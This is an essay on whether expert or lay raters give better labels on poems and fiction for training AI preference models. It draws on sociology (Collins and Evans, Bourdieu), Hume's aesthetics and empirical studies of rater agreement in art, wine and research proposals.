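In visual art, experts and lay raters apparently disagree even when they answer the same narrow question, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because lay raters report what they enjoy and experts report what they think is well made. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* reports that experts and novices differed in how much they liked artworks and how beautiful they found them. They gave similar ratings for how pleasant and how intense their emotions were, so the groups seem to have had similar feelings but drawn different conclusions from them.

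The wording of a question can still widen the gap between lay and expert verdicts. The lay judge of the Kant passage called the simpler version "effective, fluent and coherent", the three qualities the instructions had told judges to consider. The judge might have answered differently if the instructions had mentioned originality or voice. A researcher could test the effect of wording by randomly assigning each lay and expert judge one of three questions: which text they enjoyed more, which is better crafted, or which they would rather have written.

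The lay judges may have made less effort. They wrote less, often ignored the instruction to quote, and agreed with each other far less than the experts did, which is consistent with carelessness. Both groups appear to have received the same amount, $75 for ten pairs, so low pay is not an obvious reason for lower effort.

Carelessness can't explain why lay raters preferred the AI's excerpts, though. In the larger fiction study, lay raters chose the prompted AI's excerpt 57% of the time, compared with 27% for experts. If some lay raters had shared the experts' taste and the rest had clicked at random, the lay figure would have been between 27% and 50%.

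Lay raters could reach different verdicts from experts because they skim. A rater who reads quickly may choose whichever text is easier, which would look the same as preferring easy text. *Art expertise modulates the emotional response to modern art, especially abstract* reports that artists took about as long to judge the emotional effect of abstract art as of other kinds, while non-artists rated abstract art lower and judged it faster. Their short viewing time may have been a cause of their dislike or a result of it. An experimenter could test this by setting a minimum viewing or reading time for half of the lay raters. If the extra time doesn't change their verdicts, haste doesn't explain why they differ from experts.

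### Guesses about the author

Raters may also mark a text down because they suspect a machine wrote it. This can't explain every disagreement, because poets and students disagreed in 2008 about the SciFaiku poems, which were all by students. It could still explain part of the gap in studies that compare human and AI writing.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon never told the judges during the experiment that any text was by AI, but the experts may have suspected it. One writer said in the interviews that "you want to always be picking the person". Another, who claimed to be good at spotting AI-written school essays and not usually to enjoy AI writing, was surprised by the fine-tuned excerpts. Experts who reject whatever they recognise as AI would reject the prompted excerpts but lose that prejudice once fine-tuning removed the signs, and the experts' choices followed that pattern. But fine-tuning also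 removed most of the clichés and other habits that experts dislike for their own sake, so we would expect the same pattern from experts who never thought about the author. The experts' written reasons for rejecting the prompted imitation of Roxane Gay slightly favour the second explanation, because all three complained about the writing and none mentioned a machine.

Lay readers may instead mark down human poems because they suspect a machine wrote them, since Porter and Machery's readers seem to have had the wrong idea of what AI poems are like. A reader who takes a baffling line as a sign of a machine could mark down the human poem both for being difficult and for seeming artificial. Or the reader may dislike the poem first and then decide that a machine wrote it.

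Labeling texts "human" or "AI" at random would show how much a belief about the author changes each group's choices, but not whether judges who see no label act on such beliefs. To test that, a researcher could hire a writer to produce two versions of each passage, one with the clichés and over-explanation typical of prompted AI and one without, and truthfully tell the judges that a person wrote both. If experts rejected the first version as often as they rejected prompted AI, their verdict on the AI excerpts probably had little to do with who they thought wrote them.

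## What makes someone an expert, and how far do experts agree?

The researchers in the studies above chose their experts by credentials, such as published poems, a writing degree or a medical licence. Credentials make recruiting easy but don't show what the holder has learned. A graduate of a writing programme may have learned to notice things in a story that other readers miss, or may mainly have learned to like what writing teachers like. Sociologists have defended versions of both views.

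### Expertise as a real ability

From the 1970s, many sociologists of science studied how people acquire the title of expert. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, objected that this approach identifies the experts only after a dispute has ended, which doesn't help a government that has to decide during the dispute whether British beef is safe. They proposed treating expertise as something real that people have or lack, regardless of what anyone calls them. A developer hiring people to rate poems is in a similar position, because it can't wait fifty years to see which poems people still read.

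Collins and Evans argue that people gain expertise through experience in a specialist community, with or without a certificate. In one case they re-examine, sheep farmers in Cumbria knew things about their land and flocks that government scientists didn't. Collins and Evans call people like these farmers experts, and reject the phrase "lay expertise" as an oxymoron. They also hold that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. By that standard, a published novelist who labels sonnets may be a lay rater.

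Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist ability. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work, such as running a physics experiment or writing a publishable poem. Interactional expertise is the ability to understand the work and talk about it as practitioners do. A person can gain it by talking with practitioners for a long time, without ever doing the work.

The idea came partly from Collins's own experience. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans describe how Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000, he had a heated argument with the project's director about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the physicists enough about noise to justify building detectors four kilometres long. Collins could argue his side but couldn't have built the prototype or the detectors.

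Collins and Evans go further and suggest that, in principle, no test in words alone could tell someone with interactional expertise from a practitioner. They looked for the limits of this idea by testing blind people, who have spent their lives hearing sighted people talk. The tests were imitation games, in which a person answers a judge's questions while trying to pass as a member of another group. The researchers were surprised to find no limit. But they also warn against using the term loosely. Someone who claims interactional expertise has to show it, and understanding how to write a poem is not the same as being able to write one.

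### A poet, a critic, a keen reader and a crowd worker

A published poet has contributory expertise in poetry. A critic who writes no verse but has spent years talking with poets and editors has interactional expertise. People with only interactional expertise may be uncommon, since Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* says the social roles that let someone gain it without contributing to the practice are rare. Many critics have also tried to write poems or novels.

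Keen readers are harder to classify. Some of the avid readers in the translation study read 120 books a year, but a solitary reader has no practitioners to correct a misunderstanding. A reader who argued about novels every week with writers and editors could become an interactional expert without a credential.

A typical crowd worker has only the abilities that everyone in a society picks up, such as fluency in the language and some skill at judging whether a speaker seems consistent and sincere. People use this skill to choose between politicians or salespeople, but it is less useful with a language model, whose answers usually sound consistent whether or not they are right. This may be one reason lay readers of medical answers were only slightly sensitive to accuracy.

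Collins and Evans also recognise an ability to judge work that one can't do. For example, an architect who has never laid a tile can still recommend tiles. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their later book, quotes their description of this ability as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself".

Collins and Evans suspect that critics judge art better than artists do, which matters when choosing a panel. They argue that art exists to be experienced, so the best judges are probably people with special skill at experiencing it. The researchers who studied poems and fiction mostly recruited poets and fiction writers instead. Collins and Evans also say that their claim about who should judge science may not apply to art, so a developer can't simply cite them to justify paying for poets.

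### Taste as a product of class and schooling

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu took a less flattering view of cultural experts. *Distinction* (1979) draws on a 1960s survey of about 1,200 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town. Respondents' tastes in music, painting and photography followed their schooling and social class. University teachers and artists were especially likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* from a list of musical works, while manual workers more often chose the *Blue Danube*.

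When interviewers showed people a photograph of an old woman's gnarled hands, manual workers tended to talk about the woman and the hard life she must have had. An engineer in Paris thought of a servant in Flaubert. Bourdieu argued that families and schools teach some people to notice a work's form and connect it to other works of art, and that this comes more easily to those who don't have to worry about money. People then mistake this habit for natural good taste. Bourdieu called this knowledge and ease "cultural capital" because its owners can turn it into status and jobs.

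In "The Production of Belief" (1977), Bourdieu argued that dealers, publishers and critics help to create the artistic value they appear to discover. A famous signature raises the price of a painting only because enough people believe in the artist. Critics' praise and prizes work in a similar way. Poetry is an extreme case for Bourdieu, since poets write largely for other poets, and public popularity brings them little prestige and may count against them.

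Experts can perceive things that other people miss, as the engineer did with the echo of Flaubert. But Bourdieu argues that a society decides which of these perceptions earn respect, and that it tends to favour those of its better-educated members.

### A graduate hired to label fiction

Suppose a developer hires a recent graduate of an American creative writing programme to choose between pairs of short stories. On Collins and Evans's account, the graduate is a strong candidate to count as an expert, because writing workshops immerse students in the practice. Students write stories and hear other writers discuss them every week. The graduate has contributory expertise in literary short fiction, though not necessarily in romance novels or translation.

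Bourdieu would ask who gets into creative-writing programmes and what they reward. In *The Program Era* (2009), the literary historian Mark McGurl gives part of the answer for the United States. He argues that the spread of these programmes after the Second World War, from a handful to several hundred, shaped the country's serious fiction more than anything else did. Their teaching is often summed up in three mottoes: "write what you know", "show, don't tell" and "find your voice".

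These mottoes fit the expert judges' reasons in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's fiction experiment. One expert praised the voice in the story about Kant, and another objected to the Roxane Gay imitation for expressing the same feeling in five ways, which is telling instead of showing. The lay judges, who had no known workshop experience, cared more about whether the prose flowed.

McGurl admires much of the fiction the programmes produced and thinks the system helped many people write well, so his history doesn't make the graduates wrong. But the mottoes are the programmes' own standard, and not all good fiction follows them. George Eliot's narrators often explain what a character feels and what the reader should learn from it, and a graduate who applied "show, don't tell" strictly would mark those passages down. A reward model trained only on such graduates' labels might learn to do the same.

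### What the two accounts predict

If lay raters simply lack an ability that experts have, their labels should be noisier than the experts' labels but weakly correlated with them. The students who scored ten-minute stories fit this description, because they hardly agreed with each other but their average scores correlated at 0.71 with the writers' average scores.

Bourdieu thought that experts partly define their taste against popular taste. If so, lay readers and experts should sometimes rank work in opposite orders, especially in poetry. Lamb and colleagues' crowd workers rated poems by beginners above poems from *Poetry* magazine, which fits this prediction. But lay readers would produce the same reversal if they just preferred easy poems, so the result doesn't decide between the two explanations.

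The two accounts differ more clearly on the effect of upbringing. On Collins and Evans's account, two people who spend the same years among poets should end up with similar judgement, even if one is a professor's child and the other a bus driver's. Bourdieu would expect some difference in their judgement to remain, because people who grow up surrounded by books have an ease with them that is hard to acquire later. A researcher could check by asking expert raters about their parents' jobs and education.

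If reputations create value, experts should agree less when they don't know who wrote a poem. I. A. Richards's students, for example, sneered at an unsigned poem by Donne. But the published poets who scored the SciFaiku poems weren't told who wrote them either, and they still agreed with each other well above chance. Reputation therefore can't fully explain why experts agree, although Bourdieu could reply that poets with the same training recognise an approved style without knowing the author.

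The two accounts agree that people learn to judge from other people, and even Hume, who believed in good judges of art, thought they needed practice. They disagree about what a developer gets when it pays for an experienced person's label. Collins and Evans see the label as better evidence about the work, at least in the sciences, while Bourdieu sees it as evidence about the taste of one social group. On Bourdieu's account, a chatbot trained on such labels would spread that taste, as a prize jury does.

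### When to trust an expert's intuition

A more practical test from psychology is whether the experts had a chance to learn from their mistakes. Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

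They concluded that trustworthy intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of patterns from earlier cases. For this to work, the environment has to be regular enough that the same signs tend to come before the same outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because any useful public sign of a share's future price is already reflected in the price.

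Feeling sure of a judgment is a poor guide to whether it reflects expertise. Kahneman and Klein found that people can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from a lucky or mistaken one. They also call expertise "fractionated", meaning that a professional can be skilled at one task but not at a closely related one. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

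Kahneman and Klein don't discuss poetry, but their conditions can be applied to it. A poet gets quick feedback on some things, such as whether a line fits the metre or whether an image confuses members of a workshop. Poets therefore probably have good intuitions about technique and about how other poets will react. Their intuitions about whether a poem is good are probably less reliable, because the feedback is worse. If the test is whether people still read the poem in fifty years, the feedback comes too late to teach the poet anything. If the test is whether an editor accepts it, the feedback takes months, and a rejection may only mean that the issue was full.

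The feedback an editor gets can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each prediction by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing between patients, and so spread the disease and made the predictions come true. If Bourdieu is right, something similar happens when a powerful magazine editor publishes a poet. Publication makes the poet's reputation, which then seems to confirm the editor's judgement.

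Medicine meets these conditions better, because many diagnoses eventually prove right or wrong. Kahneman and Klein cite a review with two lists, one of professions where experts perform well and one of professions where they perform poorly. Physicians still appear on both lists, while court judges appear only on the second.

### The same wine twice

An expert whose judgement is stable should at least rate the same item consistently. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested this with 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received 30 wines, and the judges didn't know that three of the glasses came from the same bottle.

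About 10% of the judges scored the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than those they liked. In a follow-up, *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson proposed that a judge should reach a weighted kappa of 0.7 to count as an expert. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies would have met this threshold.

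Wine is probably especially hard to judge consistently, because a palate tires over 30 glasses and the taste of one wine affects the next. The words of a poem stay the same, but a poetry rater's mood and attention still vary, which limits how far any two raters can agree. Suppose an expert who sees the same pair of poems twice makes the same choice 80% of the time. A second expert with exactly the same taste would agree with the first only 80% of the time. Some of the disagreement between experts therefore comes from inconsistency in each expert's own choices rather than from differences in taste. To measure how much, a researcher would have to show raters the same pairs again, weeks apart so that they don't remember their answers.

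A model of an inconsistent expert can be more accurate than the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's standards consistently. A reward model might smooth out inconsistencies in a poet's judgements in the same way. But it would also keep any consistent bias, and judgements of poems can't be checked against a diagnosis as the clinicians' judgements could.

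### Experts who can't state their standards

Expert judgement is hard to write down as a rubric when experts can't explain it, as the nurses at first couldn't explain their hunches. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts, three researchers in language technology and six people from the IT industry. The experts scored business proposals, which AI systems had written from patents, on six qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for some example scores.

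The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, give the same scores as each expert. They adjusted the model's parameters through model editing, using a few examples and different amounts of the questionnaire. The figures below are averages over the nine experts, calculated from the published results.

| What the researchers used | Exact matches with the expert's score |
|---|---|
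| No information about the expert | 16% |
| Background | 29% |
| Background and stated criteria | 26% |
| Background, criteria and reasons | 24% |

Adding the stated criteria lowered the match for seven experts, raised it for one and didn't change it for another. Lin and colleagues say this is probably because experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be a later justification of the scores.

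The result is suggestive at best. For eight of the nine experts, the change was under five points. If the criteria made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. The researchers tried only one small model and one editing technique, and they didn't test whether adding irrelevant text of the same length would also have lowered the match. A person or a stronger model might make better use of the same criteria.

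Lin and colleagues also had experts score some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, but the rest changed by just one point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight.

The model matched experts on technical validity about 36% of the time but on innovativeness only 4% of the time. Random guessing would beat 4% on any scale of 20 points or fewer, so the model's innovativeness ratings were probably off in a consistent direction, for example too high. The low match rate therefore does not necessarily mean that experts' sense of innovation is especially hard to learn.

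### Agreement about research proposals

Experts also disagree about work in their own field when there is no quick way to check it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

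Baig and colleagues took each researcher's preferences between proposals and checked how often the other pair of researchers shared them. Agreement depended on how confident the researcher felt.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance agreement would be 50%, so the initial agreement of 53% gives a kappa of about 0.06. The discussions didn't raise agreement overall. They seem to have helped only when a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, and that rise, from 59% to 68%, could be due to chance because there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

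To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these 92 pairs 77% of the time. Two of the expert writers in the larger fiction study agreed about as often on the quality of prompted AI prose, with no discussion or filtering. This doesn't mean that fiction is easier to judge than research, because the writers were comparing human prose with a machine's, while the researchers were choosing between proposals by the same model.

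The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and practicality | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
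| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Nearly a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, and more time might have prevented many of them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Later evidence could settle some of the disagreements about facts. The 21% that came from weighing criteria differently are closer to differences in taste, since two well-informed people can disagree about how much novelty matters.

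### Degrees of expertise

Most of the studies so far have compared experts with people who have little or no training, but many people are somewhere in between. Kaufman, Gentile and Baer (2005), in *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same Way?*, recruited eight teenagers from a summer arts school in New Jersey that accepted 10% of applicants to its writing programme. The teenagers and 13 experts scored 28 poems and 27 stories by eighth graders, who are usually 13 or 14. The experts were four published writers, four teachers and five psychologists who study creativity.

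The teenagers' average scores correlated with the experts' at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories. Correcting for noise raises these correlations to about 0.92 and 0.95, so the two groups were using nearly the same standard. The teenagers' scores were closest to those of the published writers, whom they hoped to join. On poems, the average correlation between two teenagers was about 0.36, the same as between two experts. This was three times the figure for the ordinary students who scored the SciFaiku poems.

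Those students' average correlated only 0.22 with the poets', but the contrast with 0.78 exaggerates the effect of training. The eighth graders' poems may have varied more in basic competence, which would make them easier to rank. The arts school had also chosen the teenagers partly by their writing, so it may have picked people who already shared the experts' taste.

Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, call people in this middle group "quasi-experts" and review other evidence about them. Ratings on film websites open to anyone, which attract many enthusiasts, correlated at 0.72 with critics' ratings and 0.65 with college students' ratings. The critics' and students' ratings correlated less strongly with each other, at 0.43. In another study, experts and novices differed widely in how much they liked abstract paintings, and quasi-experts fell between them.

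More expertise doesn't always bring more agreement. In a study of children's musical compositions, music teachers agreed with each other and with music theorists, but three composers disagreed so much that the researcher couldn't use their ratings. This may be because practitioners each have strong views about how to do the work, while teachers need a shared standard. The result fits Collins and Evans's suspicion that artists aren't the best judges of art, although three composers are too few to show much.

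A little instruction may be enough for people to score work much as experts do. Kaufman and Baer describe an experiment in which five people with graduate training in psychology looked at drawings along with experts' ratings of them. They then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores on two measures correlated at 0.87 and 0.90 with those of five artists. Kaufman and Baer mention no untrained group for comparison, and simple drawings may be easy to judge. But if the instruction did produce the match, people can learn to reproduce experts' scores without years in the experts' community. Their scores would look the same whether they had learned to see what is good in a drawing or only what artists reward.

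### Shared training and accuracy

Kaufman and Baer point out that agreement doesn't prove a judgement right. They write that it would mean little if non-experts all agreed that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium. They do give weight to agreement among experts, because they accept the premise of the Consensual Assessment Technique that a field's experts have the final say. Bourdieu would ask how those people came to count as experts.

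A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose an expert's score for a poem is the sum of the poem's quality, a taste that everyone from the same school shares, and the expert's individual reaction. If these vary independently from poem to poem, with variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between two experts from the same school is

$$r_{\text{same}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_t^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

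Two published poets who scored the SciFaiku poems had an average correlation of about 0.33. Quality could account for all of that, or the shared taste could, and no amount of data from the same workshop would separate them. Experts from two schools with unrelated tastes share only the first term, so their correlation is

$$r_{\text{different}} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

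Shared training explains little of the agreement among experts if those from different schools agree as much as those from the same school, and almost all of it if agreement between schools falls to nearly zero.

The 13 experts who scored the eighth graders' work allow a rough version of this comparison, because they were writers, teachers and psychologists, who have different training. According to Kaufman and Baer, the correlations between the three groups' average scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 for stories and from 0.69 to 0.87 for poems. With only four or five people in each group, noise would limit these correlations to around 0.7 even if all 13 experts had applied the same standard. Professional training therefore seems to have made little difference to how they ranked the work.

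That is good evidence that these experts' agreement wasn't just a habit of one profession. But all 13 lived near Princeton and had a professional interest in creativity or children's writing, so they could still have learned similar standards for good writing. Eighth graders' work can also differ plainly in competence, which people with very different tastes can recognise. The ten SciFaiku poets came from a single workshop, and nearly all 28 fiction writers came from leading American programmes. To learn how much of each group's agreement was about quality, a researcher would need to give the same texts to people who learned to judge writing elsewhere, such as romance editors, performance poets or critics trained in another country.

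## Can one aesthetic judgement be better than another?

Whether a lay label on a poem can be mistaken, and not just unusual, depends on whether one aesthetic judgement can be better than another. Philosophers have argued about that since at least the eighteenth century. Even if romance editors, performance poets and workshop graduates all preferred the same poem, a lay reader who liked the other one could say that the experts had merely agreed with each other. A doctor could explain why GPT-3 was wrong to suggest lung surgery for air under the skin, but no test result can show that a rhymed poem about a goldfish is worse than an unrhymed one.

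### Equal tastes and unequal poets

The philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that people disagree about art even more than they seem to. Everyone praises elegance in writing and condemns affectation, but they apply the words to different books. Two raters could both say they want an elegant poem and then pick different ones.

Hume then argues that common sense supports the proverb that there is no point in arguing about taste, but also limits it. Some philosophers defend the proverb by saying that a feeling, unlike an opinion, isn't about anything beyond itself, so a thousand different feelings about the same poem can all be right, while only one of a thousand different opinions about the same fact can be. But people generally apply the proverb only when two works are close in quality. A person who thought John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, as good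 as John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

In the same essay, Hume thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, level with the essayist Joseph Addison, whom he thought far superior. Many readers today would put Bunyan first, so a strong feeling that one work is obviously better can evidently mislead even a careful critic.

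Hume thinks beauty is a feeling in the reader, not a property of the poem like its number of lines. But he thinks human minds are alike enough that certain features of a work tend to please anyone who is in a fit state to respond. We don't ask a person with a fever to judge flavours, and we call the colour that a healthy person sees in daylight the true colour, even if colour depends on the eye. The rules of good writing are generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and periods. If readers enjoy something that counts as a fault under one of these rules, the rule is wrong. A workshop graduate who marks down every narrator for telling instead of showing would therefore have to consider whether readers enjoy the telling.

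### The key in the wine

Hume says few people are in a fit state to judge, and he explains the main reason with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both think it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The kinsmen had what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient of a work, however small. They would have had it even if no one had found the key, though convincing anyone would have been harder. A critic can do something similar to emptying the cask by stating a principle, illustrating it with works the doubter already admires, and then pointing out that it applies to the disputed work too. A lay reader who loves a song for its delayed rhyme, for example, might come to see the same device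 in a poem that had seemed clumsy.

The key in the wine story confirmed that the wine tasted of leather and iron, but not that those tastes make wine worse. In the fiction experiment, an expert and a lay judge both noticed the conversational voice in the story about a coming-out email. They disagreed about whether it was a strength, and nothing hidden in the text could have settled that.

A good judge needs four other things. One is practice, which includes reading the same work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused. Another is comparison, since people who have seen only crude paintings will admire a crude painting. Judges must also be free of prejudice, so they have to set aside any friendship or rivalry with the author and put themselves in the position of the audience the work was made for. Finally, they need the good sense to follow how the parts of a work fit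 together and serve its purpose. People who combine all five are rare, and Hume concludes that their "joint verdict" is the true standard of taste.

A credential isn't enough to meet these criteria. The expert writers in the fiction experiment, for example, were judging their rivals. A poet who marks down a goldfish poem for lack of ambition, when the user wanted to amuse a child, has judged it from the wrong point of view. An expert who compares forty pairs in an hour probably hasn't read any of them twice. Hume also doesn't say how much good judges must agree before they have a joint verdict. By the earlier calculation, any two of the SciFaiku poets would agree on only about 61% of pairs, so a joint verdict would require a panel of them, and some pairs would remain undecided.

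### Does the argument go in a circle?

An old objection to Hume's essay is that it defines good poems as those that good judges approve, and then identifies good judges by their approval of good poems. Hume does say that the best way to identify delicate taste is to test it against models that many nations and ages have admired. If each definition depends on the other, neither helps someone who doesn't already know which poems are good. A developer has the same problem if it hires poets because they have won prizes and then calls a poem good because those poets chose it.

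Hume can partly answer the charge of circularity because he treats who is a good judge as a question of fact. The philosopher Peter Kivy argued in 1967 that people can show delicacy, good sense and freedom from prejudice outside art, so we can look for these qualities without first settling which poems are good. A researcher could test for delicacy by changing a few words in a poem and seeing who notices, or for prejudice by swapping the poets' names and seeing whose verdicts change with them. Comparison is harder to test without circularity, because a judge must have compared poor works with excellent ones, and somebody has to decide which are which.

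Hume uses the test of time to identify good works without a panel of judges. Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he pleased people in Paris and London, who had different governments, religions and languages. Envy, friendship and fashion distort a poet's reputation at first, but their effects fade. People who respond to the few works that pass this test can then judge new ones. It is less clear how this fits with the rest of Hume's essay, where the standard of taste sometimes seems to be the rules of art and sometimes the judges' verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, the essay's archaic terminology invites conflicting readings.

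The test of time works only if people still admire Homer because his poems are good. Bourdieu might suspect that they admire him because schools keep teaching the poems and publishers keep printing them.

### Do people like what they see most often?

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like things more after repeated encounters. Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, tested whether this effect helps famous paintings stay famous. He paired 66 Impressionist pictures, most of them from the collection of the painter Gustave Caillebotte, with similar pictures by the same artists. He then counted how often each appeared in Cornell University's library books and asked 166 students which picture in each pair they liked better.

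The students chose the more frequently printed picture 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. The preference was just as strong among those who had never taken an art history course. It grew with the difference in how often books had printed the two pictures (a correlation of 0.54).

Two of Cutting's results count against the idea that publishers simply print the better pictures. Children aged 6 to 9, who had seen little Impressionist art, chose the more often printed picture of each pair only 51% of the time. Cutting also showed a later class some of the pictures at the start of his lectures, for about two seconds each and without comment. Over the term, the students saw the less often printed picture of each pair four times and the other once. At the end, they chose the more often printed picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same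 pairs in the earlier class.

A follower of Hume could answer both. Children lack practice, so their indifference is no evidence that the pictures were equally good. The two pictures in each pair were by the same major artist, in the same style and usually from about the same years, so they were the kind of near-equals to which Hume thought the proverb applied. Exposure can sway a choice between two pictures by Degas, but it might not be enough to make people prefer Ogilby to Milton. Cutting concedes that quality could play some part, but prefers to explain the results by exposure alone. He is more cautious in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a later reply to a critic, where he writes that quality probably matters, that he left it out because he had no idea how to measure it, and that exposure is only one of several things that keep a painting famous.

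The obvious next step was to try works that differ more in quality. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, used paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a popular American artist whom critics regard as kitsch, and little-known ones by the admired Victorian painter John Everett Millais. As *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) describes it, 57 students saw the paintings during classes over seven weeks, some more often than others, and then rated all 60 images for liking on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their ratings of the Millais paintings didn't change significantly. (A press release, the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* more, reports that people liked the Millais paintings more after exposure, which doesn't match.)

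Meskin and colleagues suggest that repeated viewing let the students see flaws in the Kinkades, such as garish colours and hackneyed imagery. Hume had described the same effect with a florid and superficial kind of beauty, which pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. If that is right, exposure helps people perceive quality rather than replacing it.

One painter is weak evidence for this, though. Cutting points out that nobody can generalise from Kinkade to all bad art, and that a proper test would need at least two bad artists and two good ones. The Kinkades may also have been simpler or more alike, in which case people would tire of them sooner whatever their merit. In the blog post *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) suggest as a rough test that a picture is probably bad if repeated viewing makes people like it less. They considered using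 Armen Eloyan as an example of a bad artist in a follow-up, but dropped the idea because his paintings grew on them. They may have been right to change their minds about Eloyan, but if researchers drop every "bad" artist whose work they come to like, the artists who remain are bound to confirm the rule.

The same design would work with poems. Lay readers could choose between two poems, reread both over several weeks, and choose again. If their choices moved towards the poets' without any teaching, their first labels would look more like first impressions than settled tastes.

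### Why care what good judges enjoy?

Even if good judges exist and agree, it isn't obvious that their verdict should matter to anyone else. Jerrold Levinson (2002), in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem*, considers this the hardest question for Hume. A reader who enjoys rhymed verse already gets enough pleasure from it. People with finer perception and more practice may enjoy something else, but that seems to be a fact about them, not a reason for the reader to change.

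Levinson's answer also relies on the test of time. Some works have moved people in very different centuries and cultures, which suggests that they can give an unusually rewarding experience to anyone who learns to appreciate them. People who respond fully to those works are good at recognising the same capacity in other works. Their preference for a new poem is therefore evidence that it has more to offer, and a reader who wants rewarding experiences has a reason to try it. These judges have also known both kinds of pleasure, like John Stuart Mill's competent judges. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste*, which builds on Levinson, argues that people want a standard so that they can predict which works will please them most.

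On this account, a lay rater may truthfully report which poem pleases them now, but their label can still be a mistaken forecast of which would please them more after some practice. Levinson's reason is weaker for someone who will never get that practice. A person who reads two poems a year could spend longer learning to enjoy difficult verse than they ever spend enjoying it. Experts may also misjudge what the reader would lose, because a poet who has met a stock phrase a hundred times can no longer enjoy it as a newcomer does. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas dislikes the ideal itself, and thinks a world where everyone loved the same works would be desolate.

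### Claims that nobody can prove

A preference label doesn't distinguish between two kinds of liking that Immanuel Kant separated in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Someone who calls Canary wine agreeable means that it is agreeable to them, and accepts that other people may dislike it. But a person who calls a poem beautiful speaks as if everyone ought to agree. Kant observes that such a person rebukes those who judge otherwise and says they lack taste (quoted in Andow, 2022).

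Kant thought that this demand could be legitimate. In his view, the pleasure of beauty comes from the free play of imagination and understanding, which everybody has, rather than from appetite or personal interest. But nobody can prove that a poem is beautiful. A proof would need a rule that any poem with certain features is beautiful, and Kant thinks there is no such rule. A majority doesn't prove it either, because a reader can still find a poem dull after a hundred other people have praised it.

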